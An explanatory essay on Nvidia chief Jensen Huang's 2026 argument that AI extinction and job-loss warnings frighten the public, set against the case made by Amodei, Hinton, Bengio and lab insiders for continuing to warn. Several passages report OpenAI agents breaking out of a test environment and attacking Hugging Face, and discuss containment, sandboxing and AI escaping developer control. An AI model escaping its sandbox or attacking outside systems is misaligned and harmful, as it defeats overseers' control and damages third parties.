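# Jensen Huang's claim that AI warnings are scaring the public

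## The July 2026 interview and its setting

In a July 2026 interview with the news outlet Axios, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, dismissed as "complete nonsense" the common predictions that artificial intelligence (AI) will end humanity and that it will destroy half of American jobs. He argued that such talk scares people away from a technology they should be using. The heads of several AI companies, some of them Nvidia's customers, have warned governments and the public that their products could do enormous harm, and Huang was in effect asking them to change their tone. Axios' *Behind the Curtain — Jensen vs. Dario* (2025) reports that Huang and his best-known opponent, Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic, both expect AI to be smarter than people soon. They disagree about which harms are likely and how the people who build the technology should talk about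 them.

Huang founded Nvidia in 1993 and has run it ever since, according to the speaker biography in Webex's *The AI Factory*. The company first became known for its graphics processors for computer games. These chips do many simple calculations at once, which AI models also need, and Nvidia now makes most of the chips companies use to train and run advanced AI. By July 2026 it was the world's most valuable public company, according to Axios' *Nvidia's Huang says no chip bust "for a while"* (2026). Huang also has influence in the White House. In *Jensen Huang on his relationship with Trump*, Boak (2026) quotes him as saying that the president "calls me in the middle of the night".

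Anthropic makes the Claude AI models using chips it buys from Nvidia. Anthropic, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind are among the few frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that people may one day lose control of AI systems smarter than they are, and that malicious users could use AI for bioweapons or cyberattacks long before then. Fortune (2025) reported those concerns along with his forecast that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs.

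### The interview

Mike Allen, a co-founder of Axios, interviewed Huang for about an hour on Tuesday 21 July 2026 for the outlet's video series "Behind the Curtain". They met in Fort Worth, Texas, where the Taiwanese manufacturer Wistron was opening a plant to build and test AI supercomputers for Nvidia. *'Made in Texas, USA'* (2026), a Dallas Morning News story that the site's developer, Hillwood, republished, describes a ceremony at which executives signed the first Nvidia "superchip" from the plant and Huang compared AI data centres to roads and railways. Wistron had said it would invest $761 million in two such Texas sites and create more than 800 jobs, which suited Huang's argument in the interview that AI creates work.

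Axios released the conversation in pieces, so press reports of it carry different dates. An article on Wednesday 22 July covered Chinese AI models. In that morning's newsletter, Axios (2026), Allen writes that Huang spoke to him "yesterday", which dates the recording to Tuesday 21 July. Axios published the remarks on extinction and jobs on Thursday 23 July, with the full video, and Huang's views on whether the chip boom would end on Friday 24 July.

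Thursday's main article, Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington*, opens with Huang's warning to policymakers not to let "science fiction" fears drive policy. "The fact that this is going to be the end of humanity," Huang said, "it's complete nonsense." He said the same of the idea that AI "is going to destroy half of the American jobs." He gave no probability or time frame for either statement. "All of the evidence points exactly to the opposite," he added, as quoted in The Next Web's *Jensen Huang calls the AI jobs panic ‘complete nonsense’*.

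Huang's denial about jobs is less sweeping than it sounds. He granted that call-centre work was "very likely to be highly automated", but disputed that losing tasks means losing jobs. Reading scans, for example, is one task in a radiologist's job, which also includes guiding patients through an illness, and Huang thinks the job survives when a machine takes over the scans.

The next statement in Axios' account bears most on the question of tone, and it is a paraphrase. Axios wrote that Huang held that scaring workers and companies away from using AI "poses the greater danger". Allen's first-person account for Axios has "a greater danger", and neither version presents the phrase as a direct quotation. It is also unclear what the danger is greater than. Huang could mean that it is greater than the harms that Amodei and others describe, which would be a bold ranking of risks. He could equally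 mean that the United States stands to lose more by using AI too little than by using it too much. The News International's *Huang says AI warnings are 'scaring' the public* (2026) reports him this second way. That reading is much easier to defend, and it doesn't require anyone to settle how likely a catastrophe is.

Huang also urged policymakers in Washington to consult more than "one or two" CEOs before they restrict the technology, and not to legislate for scenarios that have yet to happen. Only "one or two" is a direct quote. The Next Web reports that he advised the Trump administration to talk to many scientists instead of one or two, which is different advice, since a government could consult every chief executive in the industry without hearing from an independent researcher. He told officials not to imagine an AI future "that is just not true — it's science fiction", and said some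 companies "hope that the government would be helpful in creating regulations to their advantage". When Allen asked whether he feared the administration would overcorrect, he said yes. The scenarios that could be described as yet to happen changed on the day of the interview, when OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

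### Whether the warnings have "done their job"

The News International opens its report by saying that Huang thinks warnings about AI's dangers "have done their job" and that it is time for a different conversation. The wording is that of the reporter, Pareesa Afreen, who does not present it as a quotation, and Axios' articles on the interview quote Huang saying nothing like it. Afreen also writes, in her own words, that Huang thinks the general public has already heard how powerful AI is, and that he wants the industry to be more prudent because the rhetoric has itself become a problem.

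The closest direct quotation comes from The Next Web. Huang said that talk of a singularity (a hypothetical point at which AI advances beyond human understanding), of the world as a computer simulation, and of conscious machines was "all made up". He added, "It's fine to warn people. It's absolutely inappropriate to make things up." TechCentral.ie's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang calls fear of mass job losses* (2026) paraphrases him as saying that caution is necessary but inventing existential threats is out of place.

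These positions have different implications for accurate warnings, so it matters which one Huang holds. If the warnings have already served their purpose, even an accurate one is now unnecessary because the public has heard it. If warning people is fine but making things up is not, an accurate warning remains welcome however often people have heard it, and critics of a forecast have to show that nothing supports it. Huang's quoted words support the second position. The first rests on one reporter's summary of an hour-long conversation, though that summary may be fair.

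Four months earlier, in March 2026, he had drawn the line in yet another place. Asked about Anthropic, he said, "Warning is good, scaring is less good," according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia’s Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering* (2026). Here he objects to frightening people, which a true statement can do as easily as a false one. A reasonable reading of the distinction is that warning people means telling them about a possible harm so that they can prevent it or prepare for it, while scaring them leaves them frightened and no better able to act or judge.

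### The executives Huang did not name

Huang named no company or person when he criticised the warnings. Allen had asked him why people in Asia are so much more optimistic about AI. According to The Next Web, Huang replied that doomers "spend too much time theorizing about these science fiction outcomes", and that this "makes them sound smart". "Doomer" is a dismissive label for someone who says AI may cause catastrophe. When Allen pressed him on whether he meant his fellow chief executives, Huang softened his criticism.

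Reporters still took him to mean Amodei, for several reasons. Afreen pointed to Amodei's job forecast and to Anthropic's research on whether Claude shows signs of something approaching human-like thought, a subject close to the machine consciousness that Huang had just dismissed. Axios noted that Amodei had been at the centre of fights with the Pentagon and the White House over how the government should use advanced AI. The two men had also argued about jobs in the summer of 2025, through separate interviews with Axios, and Huang had named Amodei when rejecting his forecast.

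The inference is sound, though the match is inexact. Amodei's forecast covered entry-level white-collar work, whereas the claim Huang called nonsense covered half of all American jobs. Anthropic and OpenAI have also both pressed the government to take advanced systems seriously, and Nvidia supplies both. Elsewhere in the interview, Huang did name Anthropic, to take its side. The company had restricted access to Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, and Huang wanted the model open to everyone, with testing and quick repairs instead of limits on access. "Holding Anthropic back is not in the benefit of the United States," he said. At least as he put it to Allen, he objected to the company's caution and the way its leaders talk, but was happy to see it sell more AI.

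### The dispute over Chinese models

The advice to policymakers came in a week when Washington had a specific decision to make. On 16 July the Beijing company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run once the developer posts them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *As Washington panics about Chinese AI*, reports that it could compete in some coding tests with Fable 5, Anthropic's most advanced public model at the time. Kimi K3 cost $15 per million output tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with $50 for Fable 5. Nvidia and other chip stocks fell, partly because investors feared that cheaper and more efficient models would weaken the case for building so many data centres.

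The White House was reportedly considering requiring American companies that use Chinese models to guarantee security and accept liability for a breach, among other conditions. Officials worried about surveillance by China and about the survival of American AI firms. According to Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying for restrictions and accused Chinese rivals of copying their models' abilities. This method, called distillation, involves training a new model on an existing model's answers, which gives it some of the same skill at a fraction of the cost.

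On Tuesday, hours before Huang's interview with Allen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that the administration was examining Chinese models for stolen intellectual property and could respond with sanctions. On Wednesday, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology to build Kimi and said it had probably trained its models on Nvidia chips. Later that day, Bessent spoke of "industrial-scale distillation attacks". The Commerce Department's export-control bureau told Axios that it was investigating possible export violations involving Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The News International reported that China rejected the charge against Moonshot.

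Huang recorded the interview the day before Kratsios spoke, when Bessent's first threat was the only one that had been made. It was therefore not Nvidia's answer to Kratsios, though readers who came across it on Thursday could easily take it as one. Huang defended distillation itself, saying, "Learning from AI, learning from other sources of knowledge, is fundamental to intelligence." He accepted that companies should face consequences if they break contracts or violate privacy.

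He defended the models on both security and commercial grounds. He called it a "misconception" that a downloaded Chinese model gives Beijing a back door, because a company can customise the model and run it in a sealed environment that limits what it can reach. He also thought open models were safer in general, because outside researchers can inspect them and find their weaknesses, and because a world that depends on a single model has a single point of failure. He saw "zero possibility" that China would drive the American labs out of the market. He expected free models to introduce more people to AI, many of whom would later pay for a closed service that is more reliable and easier to use.

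The dispute lends some support to his remark about companies that want regulations to their advantage. Limits on Chinese open-weight models would have protected OpenAI and Anthropic from cheap competition, whatever the merits of the security case. Nvidia stood to gain if there were no such limits, and Huang openly said of open models that whenever people use more AI, "you'll have to sell a lot more NVIDIA computers".

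## Huang's argument and how it developed

Huang had been arguing since at least January 2026 that the people who build AI should talk about it differently, and he was still arguing it in late September. He never set the case out in order. It came in pieces, on podcasts and conference stages, often in reply to a question about somebody else. Put as strongly as his remarks allow, it has four premises:

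1. Politicians and the public have already heard that AI may be dangerous.
2. The gravest predictions go beyond the evidence.
3. These predictions deter people from using AI, from entering useful careers and from investing in safer systems, and they distort policy.
4. The damage is now greater than the good that further warnings would do.

Huang's conclusion is that the leaders of the industry should change their tone.

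### How well the premises hold up

The idea that everyone has heard the warnings comes mainly from The News International's summary of the July interview, but Huang had said something close to it four months earlier. In All-In's *Jensen Huang LIVE* (2026), the transcript of a podcast interview held in March at Nvidia's annual GTC conference, he said, "There was a time when nobody listened to us," but added that AI had since become so important to society and national security that "our words do matter". Exaggeration can do more harm when people are listening, because it can influence governments. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), recorded at the same conference, he said he had been surprised by how deeply "doomers" were integrated into Washington and how much they had affected policymakers' thinking. If he is right, the warnings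 have reached the people with the most power to respond, though this doesn't show whether those people have done anything useful about them.

Huang's complaint about evidence is most persuasive when it is modest. On the GTC panel, he said that nobody can completely predict the future and did not call catastrophe impossible. He also said that technology leaders should show more humility, and that extreme claims without evidence could do more damage than people think.

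He likes to illustrate this with a failed forecast. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist often called the "godfather of AI", once advised hospitals to stop training radiologists because software would soon read scans better than they could. Huang told the story in May, without naming Hinton, in a conversation transcribed as Milken Institute's *Leading in the Age of AI*. In his version, the forecast was right about the software, but departments that could read more scans took more patients and wanted more radiologists. The story suggests that a scientist can understand a machine and still misjudge how society will use it. It is weaker evidence that scientists will misjudge how the machine itself will behave. The same humility about forecasts would also prevent Huang from ruling out a catastrophe.

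By May he was less modest, telling Becky Quick of CNBC that AI is not alive and has no consciousness, and that "I know exactly what it is". He asked how engineers could keep improving AI if they didn't know how it was built. Their improvements show that they know how to build it, but not that they can foresee everything it will do. Huang had admitted ten minutes earlier that an engineer "can't think of every possible way something could malfunction" and has to try products out in the marketplace.

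Huang told Quick that the worst outcome for the United States would be for science-fiction stories to make AI so unpopular or frightening that Americans did not use it, rather than for another country to get AI, since everybody should have it. He told Stratechery that Europe invented many of the technologies of the last industrial revolution, but America left it behind by putting them to use. He fears that the United States will now be the one left behind. A member of the GTC panel gave nuclear power as another example, saying that China was building 100 fission reactors while America was building none. The same speaker put AI's popularity in the United States at 17%.

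Huang makes a similar argument about careers. Ma (2026), in *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a ‘God complex’*, quotes him as saying that if warnings persuade graduates not to become software engineers and the country turns out to need more of them, "that's hurtful". He argues that demand for programming isn't fixed. The world may want a trillion lines of code where it once wanted a billion, so cheaper code could mean more work for engineers.

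His claim about investment is the most surprising of the four, and his own figures count against it. In January he said that doom-laden messages were "scaring people from making investments in AI that make it safer", according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensun Huang critiques 'well respected people'*. He believes that safety comes from progress, and would rather ride in a modern car than in one from 100 years ago because it has more technology. On that view, frightening talk makes AI more dangerous by reducing funding for the work that makes it safer. But in May he said that investors had put $100 billion into start-ups the year before, which he called the largest investment in human history. By September he was speaking of $500 billion of venture capital in six months, according to 董's report on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*. He also argued in September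 that too little of the money goes to safety, but fear of AI would be a strange explanation for that.

Huang has worried about two opposite policy mistakes. In January he thought frightened governments would write rules that suffocate start-ups. In September he told CBS News that the companies raising the alarm were "asking to be relieved of the laws we do have", by which he meant antitrust and product liability law (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). Antitrust law limits what competitors may agree on, so it is an obstacle to any pact to slow down together. The two worries are compatible, because alarm might produce too much law in one place and too little in another, but they call for different responses. Huang has not said which mistake he thinks more likely.

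The last premise, that the damage now outweighs the good, has the least support. Suppose that one more warning would lower the chance of a catastrophe by an amount d, that the catastrophe would do harm L, and that the fear the warning spreads would do harm C. The warning is worth giving if

d × L > C

Human extinction would kill about eight billion people, so a warning that lowered its chance by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average. It would take a lot of lost adoption to outweigh that. Huang therefore needs d, the amount by which a warning reduces the risk, to be very close to zero. It would be zero if everyone had already absorbed the message and repeating it changed nothing, or if there were no chance of catastrophe. If his January remark about investment is right, d is negative, and frightening people increases the danger.

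Huang's conclusion is about tone, however, so he has much less to prove. He asked technology leaders to be more circumspect, moderate and balanced, but did not ask them to keep quiet. The relevant comparison is therefore between a frightening warning and a calm one with the same content. If the calm one protects people equally well and puts fewer of them off AI, Huang is right even if his opponents are right about the risk. He has offered no evidence that calm warnings work as well, but a worried listener has more reason to accept this version of his argument than any other.

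### Warning, scaring and making things up

Huang said "Warning is good, scaring is less good" in an answer about Anthropic, which had fallen out with the Pentagon over a contract. One of the All-In hosts had asked what he would have told Amodei and his team to do differently. Huang began by saying he admired Anthropic's focus on security and safety, and he called its desire to warn people about what the technology can do "really terrific". He approved of warnings about capability but disliked catastrophic claims that he thought had no support.

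Well before July, Huang was also accusing people of making things up. In the Stratechery interview, he spoke of "incredible stories that are being invented" to frighten policymakers who don't understand the technology well. He contrasted people who are "genuinely being concerned" with people who create "rhetoric that scares people".

Huang judges statements by whether any evidence supports them and by whether the listener can do anything with them, but he doesn't separate these two standards. Scaring people is a separate fault from making things up only if it means giving them nothing they can use. But when Huang explains what is wrong with scaring people, he usually says that the claims lack evidence, which makes the two faults hard to tell apart.

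Anthropic's caution over Claude Mythos is a good example of a warning. The model already existed, and restricting access gave companies time to protect themselves before hackers could use it. Huang responded with a plan. He told Quick that the best defence was a large number of cheap open-source models, "swarms of white blood cells" that detect a threat and shut it out. He reasoned that an attacker has to pick one front door, while defenders can guard all of them. Yet in the same answer he complained that "the doomers want to scare you" by talking as if they had the world's biggest weapon. Both remarks concerned the same facts about Mythos, and he objected to how dramatically they were presented.

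Hinton's estimate of the chance that AI will destroy humanity is a good example of scaring. Quick quoted it as 20 to 30 percent. Ezra Klein, who interviewed Huang for The New York Times in September, quoted a 10 percent chance of societal destruction. Most people who hear such a number can neither check it nor do anything about it. It could still help a legislator decide how much to spend on safety research, or a student choose what to study. Scientists speaking in public cannot choose their listeners, so the same estimate scares some people and informs others.

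The claim that nobody understands AI at all is a reasonable example of making things up. Huang rightly rejected it on the GTC panel, saying that engineers understand a lot about the technology. But developers can't always predict what a model will do, and policymakers should hear that. One can correct the exaggeration without claiming, as Huang did in May, to know exactly what AI is.

The radiology forecast, the example Huang returns to most often, doesn't fit any of these categories. It was made sincerely, drew on real progress in reading scans, and included advice for students and hospitals, so it was a warning by any reasonable standard. But it was wrong about what would happen to radiologists' jobs, and Huang thinks that following it would have left the world short of radiologists. Here he is objecting to the forecast's inaccuracy, which a calmer tone would not have fixed.

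### January to June 2026

Huang was more generous to his opponents in January than he later became. On the podcast No Priors that month, he estimated that 90% of the messaging about AI was doom and pessimism, and he said well-respected people had done "a lot of damage". He also granted that "a lot of very sensible things are being said". When Elad Gil, one of the hosts, asked whether the people briefing governments wanted regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the regulated companies instead of the public, Huang said he didn't know.

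PC Gamer noticed that a few minutes earlier Huang had said, "I guess someday we will have God AI." The phrase was odd for someone who objects to mystical language about software, though he meant a single system that is supremely good at every kind of language, including those of genes, molecules and physics. He put its arrival on a "biblical" or "galactic" timescale and thought no company was anywhere near it.

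In March he was more willing to discuss motives. He told Stratechery that raising alarm sometimes helps people raise money and sometimes helps them secure regulatory capture, though he also called them "incredibly smart people" and expected them to regret raising alarm when the public turned on the industry. He was troubled by polls that showed AI becoming less popular, and asked listeners to imagine the same thing happening to electricity or the internet. On the GTC panel he urged policymakers not to let policy get too far ahead of the technology. In July he gave Washington much the same advice, telling it not to legislate for scenarios that had yet to happen.

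Huang's explanation had changed again by the end of April, when he spoke to the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank (Ma's report appeared on 2 May). He said it was "ridiculous" to scare people into believing that AI would threaten humanity's existence, destroy democracy or eliminate half of entry-level jobs. Such predictions, he said, come from "people who are like me, CEOs", who adopt a "God complex" and soon think they know everything. He was accusing them of overconfidence rather than dishonesty, and he accepted that they were trying to help. He also thought it important to argue for guardrails.

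Before the Axios interview, Huang explained his views on safety most fully in his May conversation with Quick. He described himself as a pragmatist. He said making AI safe was the industry's responsibility "because only we know how to do that", and compared the work to making an aeroplane safe with redundant systems and many kinds of sensor. Quick objected that an aeroplane can't decide to fly itself into the ground. Huang replied that chatbots' guardrails had improved greatly in two years because people found ways around them and companies fixed the faults. His reply describes well how ordinary products get safer, but it doesn't answer Quick's objection, which was about a failure so serious that there might be no chance to fix it afterwards.

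Huang supported some regulation. He said that an AI built into a medical scanner should meet the rules for medical instruments, and that a self-driving car should have to pass a driving test. He wanted countries to agree not to use powerful AI against each other, as they have done with chemical and nuclear weapons. He also agreed that AI would disrupt work and that some jobs would disappear.

Quick then asked whether Hinton was wrong to see any chance of human extinction, or only wrong about the percentage. Huang chose neither option and said Hinton was "completely wrong" to overlook all the smart people working to prevent it. He said that some people were trying to make AI smarter, but ten times as many were working to keep it safe, accurate and useful. Huang was describing a danger that a great deal of work keeps in check, which differs considerably from the "complete nonsense" remark of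 July.

### August to November 2026

President Donald Trump went further than Huang when he phoned him on stage at the All-In Summit, a conference run by the podcast's hosts, and called the fear of AI a hoax. Huang did not adopt the word, according to The Next Web's Dina (2026) in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*. He said that apocalyptic predictions were not grounded in science, which criticizes the evidence without accusing anyone of deliberate deception. He also advised any company that believed it was out of control to pace itself or stop for a while.

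On 18 September CBS News released the first part of an interview in which Huang said there was "a 0% chance" that the world would end in 2030. In Dina's paraphrase, he also wanted the industry to go as fast as it could "irrespective of anyone else". Dina argues that Huang had hardened his position within weeks. Earlier he had made a judgement about evidence and told worried companies to slow down, but now he was making a claim about probability and telling everyone to speed up.

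Dina's headline dates the advice about pacing to August, but the article connects it with the All-In Summit, which took place in mid-September. If Huang gave the advice there, he made the two statements only days apart and is less likely to have changed his mind. Dina was also working from an excerpt. In the full interview, broadcast on Sunday 20 September, Huang said that compromising safety "can't happen" and that the industry should go "as fast as we can, but not faster than we should". He called concerns about AI safety legitimate and said companies should devote engineering resources to safety and verification. These remarks are close to what he had said about pacing.

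Dina has a better case on the number, because Huang had not put a probability on extinction in July, and zero leaves no room for doubt. But the September statement covers much less time. In July he dismissed the end of humanity without giving a date, while on CBS he was talking about 2030, so someone could agree with the later statement and still worry about 2040. CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026) reports that he was rejecting predictions that AI could destroy humanity "in a few years".

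In March Huang had been objecting to the way people talked about AI, but by September his opponents were asking for more. Amodei was calling for the industry to slow the development of capable models, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had begun to say similar things. Trump had rejected calls for more regulation, arguing that existing criminal and civil law could handle AI, and Huang took nearly the same view on CBS. He said that the people predicting doom "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", but admitted that he didn't know what those reasons were.

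The Klein interview, published on 23 September, suggests that Huang had not simply become more dismissive. Much of it was about the OpenAI agents that had broken out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Dina (2026), in *'Don't ship the product'*, reports that Huang saw two engineering problems in the incident. The first was containment, which he said testers should ensure by isolating an agent in a sealed environment, or sandbox. The second was alignment, by which he meant telling an agent clearly what it must not do in pursuit of its goal. He said a company should not ship a product that isn't ready. If labs say they can't contain their experiments, he added, "the answer is that we have to shut the labs down".

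This statement was conditional, as the longer quotation in TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut* (2026) shows. Huang argued that if a company really believes its technology is too powerful to control, it should stop, and should not ask for relief from product liability law. He was not claiming that the labs had lost control, and he was partly trying to expose what he saw as an inconsistency in their position. Still, few of the people he calls doomers could ask for a more drastic remedy than shutting down.

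Klein brought up a letter from more than 1,300 lab employees, who wrote that competition made it very hard for any company to slow down alone. Huang disagreed, saying that nobody was forcing the labs to ship untested products and that companies that shipped unsafe ones would face civil and possibly criminal liability. But he supported the letter's call for third-party safety auditors. He said Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verification and 20% into design, whereas most AI labs put 80% into capability. He expected the labs to reverse that balance.

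The figure is hard to reconcile with what Huang told Quick in May. He dismissed Hinton's fears then because, he said, ten times as many people were working on making AI safe and useful as on making it smarter. The two claims aren't strictly comparable, because in May he was counting people worldwide, including those who stop chatbots from getting facts wrong, while in September he was talking about effort inside the labs. But the labs build the systems Hinton worries about. If they spend most of their effort on capability, Huang's main reason for discounting the danger is much weaker than it sounded.

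*黄仁勋最新访谈* (冷眸, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, observes that Huang kept recasting Klein's questions in engineering terms. He did not deny the risks, but he objected to making them mysterious. Klein had asked what should happen if labs cannot tell whether a model is safe, and whether ordinary software methods would still work for AI that improves itself. "Don't ship it until it's ready" is sound advice for a company that can tell when its product is ready, but it doesn't help much if the tests are unreliable, which was Klein's worry. Independent auditors would help somewhat, though they would need reliable tests too.

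Huang criticized the people giving warnings more harshly that week than he had in the spring. He told Klein that Hinton's estimate had no basis in science or research and that it was "irresponsible to say all that". *Enough predictions*, an Axios report (Scribner, 2026), quotes him calling predictions of doom "hurtful". A day later, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that he considered fears of an existential threat a distraction. In January he had found sensible things in what those giving warnings said, but by the autumn he mostly wanted them to stop predicting.

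Huang's demands on the labs had grown at the same time. In the spring he talked about guardrails and aeroplanes, and by September he wanted outside auditors, proper containment and for the labs to reverse their priorities. In October, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI* (Hong, 2026) described Nvidia as stepping in to prevent further breaches by AI agents. Throughout the year, Huang feared that Americans would be too frightened to use AI and believed that safety is a job for engineers.

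NVIDIA announced on 12 November that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and director, effective immediately. Franzen (2026) writes in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang resigns* that Huang resigned after New York Times reports about his private life. He does not appear to have spoken publicly about AI warnings since.

### If the danger is nil, what job did the warnings do?

The claim that the warnings have done their job conflicts with the claim that the danger is zero. A warning does its job by helping people avoid or prepare for a harm. If the harm was never going to happen, the warnings served no purpose, and Huang should call them a mistake from the beginning. The phrase about having done their job is a reporter's, but Huang praised Anthropic in March for warning people, so he should explain what good warnings achieve.

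Huang's best reply would be that warnings about capability and safety differ from predictions of extinction, so he can welcome the first and dismiss the second without contradicting himself. The useful warnings were that a model could break into computer systems, that chatbots' guardrails had gaps, or that an agent might escape from its test environment. Companies could respond to each of these, and Huang thinks they should, but predictions of extinction gave them nothing to fix. His statements on CBS fit this reading well, because he called safety concerns legitimate in the same interview in which he put the chance of doomsday at zero.

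The reply clears him of contradiction, but the two subjects are hard to separate. People who fear catastrophe mostly worry that AI systems will escape their developers' control and pursue an objective by means nobody intended. Huang identified the same two failures, of containment and alignment, in the OpenAI incident. His opponents expect such failures to become far more serious as AI becomes more capable, while he expects engineers to bring them under control first. The two sides disagree about how well the engineering will go, and calling one side's subject safety and the other's science fiction doesn't settle that disagreement.

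Huang's answer to Quick makes the difficulty worse. If the risk of extinction is low because thousands of people are working to prevent it, the risk will stay low only while they keep working, and warnings help persuade people to do that work and companies to pay for it. By September he was saying that most labs still had the balance between capability and safety backwards. If he is right, even the warnings he approves of have not yet led most labs to correct it.

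## The case for continuing to warn

The people Huang wants to change their tone have different roles in AI. Amodei runs a company that builds the technology he warns about. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, did much of the research behind today's AI, and both now campaign for limits on it. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after four months there. He wrote on X that the people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

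They disagree about whether anyone with such fears should work at a frontier lab, but all of them think it is too early to stop warning. The case for continuing has four parts: people who build AI owe the public what they know, hearing about a danger doesn't protect anyone from it, precautions take years to prepare, and a warning that works may look mistaken afterwards.

### What builders owe the public

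Huang and Anthropic had argued about openness a year before the July 2026 interview. At the VivaTech trade show in Paris in June 2025, Huang said he disagreed with "almost everything" Amodei says. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything* (Nolan, 2025) lists three beliefs that Huang attributed to Amodei, namely that AI is so scary that only Anthropic should build it, so expensive that nobody else should, and so powerful that everyone will lose their jobs. Huang wanted companies to let outsiders see their work. "Don't do it in a dark room," he said, "and tell me it's safe." Anthropic answered that Amodei had never claimed that only his company could build AI safely. He had called for a national transparency standard, covering Anthropic too, so that the public and policymakers would know what the models could do and be able to prepare.

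Huang and Anthropic were both asking for openness, but they meant different things by it. Huang likes models that outsiders can inspect for themselves. Anthropic keeps its models closed and offers to publish what it learns about them, so outsiders have to take more on trust.

The following month Axios reported both men's views. Huang called the leaders giving warnings "really, really consequential and smart people", but said that scaring people "goes too far" and that history was against them. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and its head of policy, replied to Axios that producers of the technology have "an obligation to be transparent and clear-eyed" about its effects, and that people should discuss those effects openly and prepare for them.

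Clark's argument depends on the labs knowing things that other people don't, which they do, at least for a while. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that lab staff work with new models weeks before the public sees them, and have early training data on later models months before. They are often warning about progress that no one else can see, including the government. If they keep quiet, the rest of the world finds out when the product arrives or when something goes wrong.

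Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers try to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising advanced models, wrote in support that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes both men. If they are right, the public has been hearing less alarm than the people building AI feel, and a calmer tone would widen that gap.

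Amodei and Hinton have both answered Huang by appealing to this duty. At a White House lunch on 29 September 2026, Huang and other technology leaders questioned Amodei about his public warnings, and he replied that it was important to be honest. *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026) takes this account from The Wall Street Journal, which relied on unnamed people familiar with the conversation.

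Huang called Hinton's estimate of the risk irresponsible. The 21st Century Business Herald, a Chinese newspaper, reported on 30 November that Hinton replied that researchers would be irresponsible if they believed AI threatens human survival and said nothing. According to the Chinese technology site 快科技, he also thinks the fear of causing public panic is no reason to avoid the subject.

In his September interview with Klein, Huang said that people should not assume that sounding an alarm helps society, and that a prediction does not become science because a scientist makes it, according to the Korean outlet NewsTomato. Hinton's reply does not address these objections, which are not mainly about sincerity. Sincere belief gives someone a good reason to speak, but it doesn't make a particular number well founded.

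The duty to inform is therefore narrower than its defenders suggest. It covers what builders have seen, such as test results, accidents and the abilities of unreleased models. It applies less to forecasts, because seeing the next model early doesn't show someone what will happen over the next decade. Coxon was well placed to report what his colleagues believe, but less so to know whether they are right. Axios called such warnings vague and "impossible to validate or appraise", though it also thought it reckless to ignore them.

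Outside checks would help with this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, the same kind of access as employees. The evaluators would report incidents and examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. This partly answers Huang's complaint about the dark room, since people outside Anthropic would have examined its work.

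### Awareness without protection

On this view, a warning has succeeded only when precautions exist, however many people have heard it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the study of how to make AI reliably do what people intend), publicly agreed with Coxon. He added that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and is not clearly on track to get one (Fortune, 2026).

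To make the point, Bengio recalls in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), an open letter to AI researchers, that the United States offered at the United Nations in 1946 to place the atomic bomb under international control. The American delegate, Bernard Baruch, described the decision as a choice between "the quick and the dead." The United States had already dropped the bomb twice and the delegates knew it was dangerous, but the plan failed within a year because neither side would leave the arms race first.

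The example shows that a warning can still be needed after people have heard it. But it also supports Huang's position, because complete awareness of the danger did not lead to protection in 1946, and more awareness may not lead to it now. Bengio himself doubts that governments will regulate AI in time, even though the companies are asking them to. Another warning is worthwhile only if it makes some precaution more likely.

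Coxon's post is a hard case because Forlini (2026) complained that it left the public anxious and unsure what to do, which is close to what Huang means by scaring people. The post had more than 150 million views. But The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that Coxon also called on other staff to rethink their work. An engineer at a frontier lab can act on that advice, unlike most people who saw the post.

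Other warnings come with a request to governments or companies. Bengio wants guardrails like those on nuclear arms (BNN Bloomberg, *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns*, 2026). David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and argued that labs should operate like nuclear plants (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026). When Hinton answered Huang's criticism in October, he also joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI (Constantin, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, 2026). These proposals may not work, but they give the listener something to support or oppose.

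In June 2026, after Huang had accused chief executives of a "God complex", Amodei told Bloomberg's Emily Chang that he discusses possible remedies, including tax policy, in every interview. He blamed social media for cutting his remarks into three-second clips that make them look like marketing. "No doom is coming," he said, but people should see the problem coming, as quoted in The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026). His complaint is fair, but he knows by now that his remarks will be clipped, so he could put the remedy in the same sentence as the threat.

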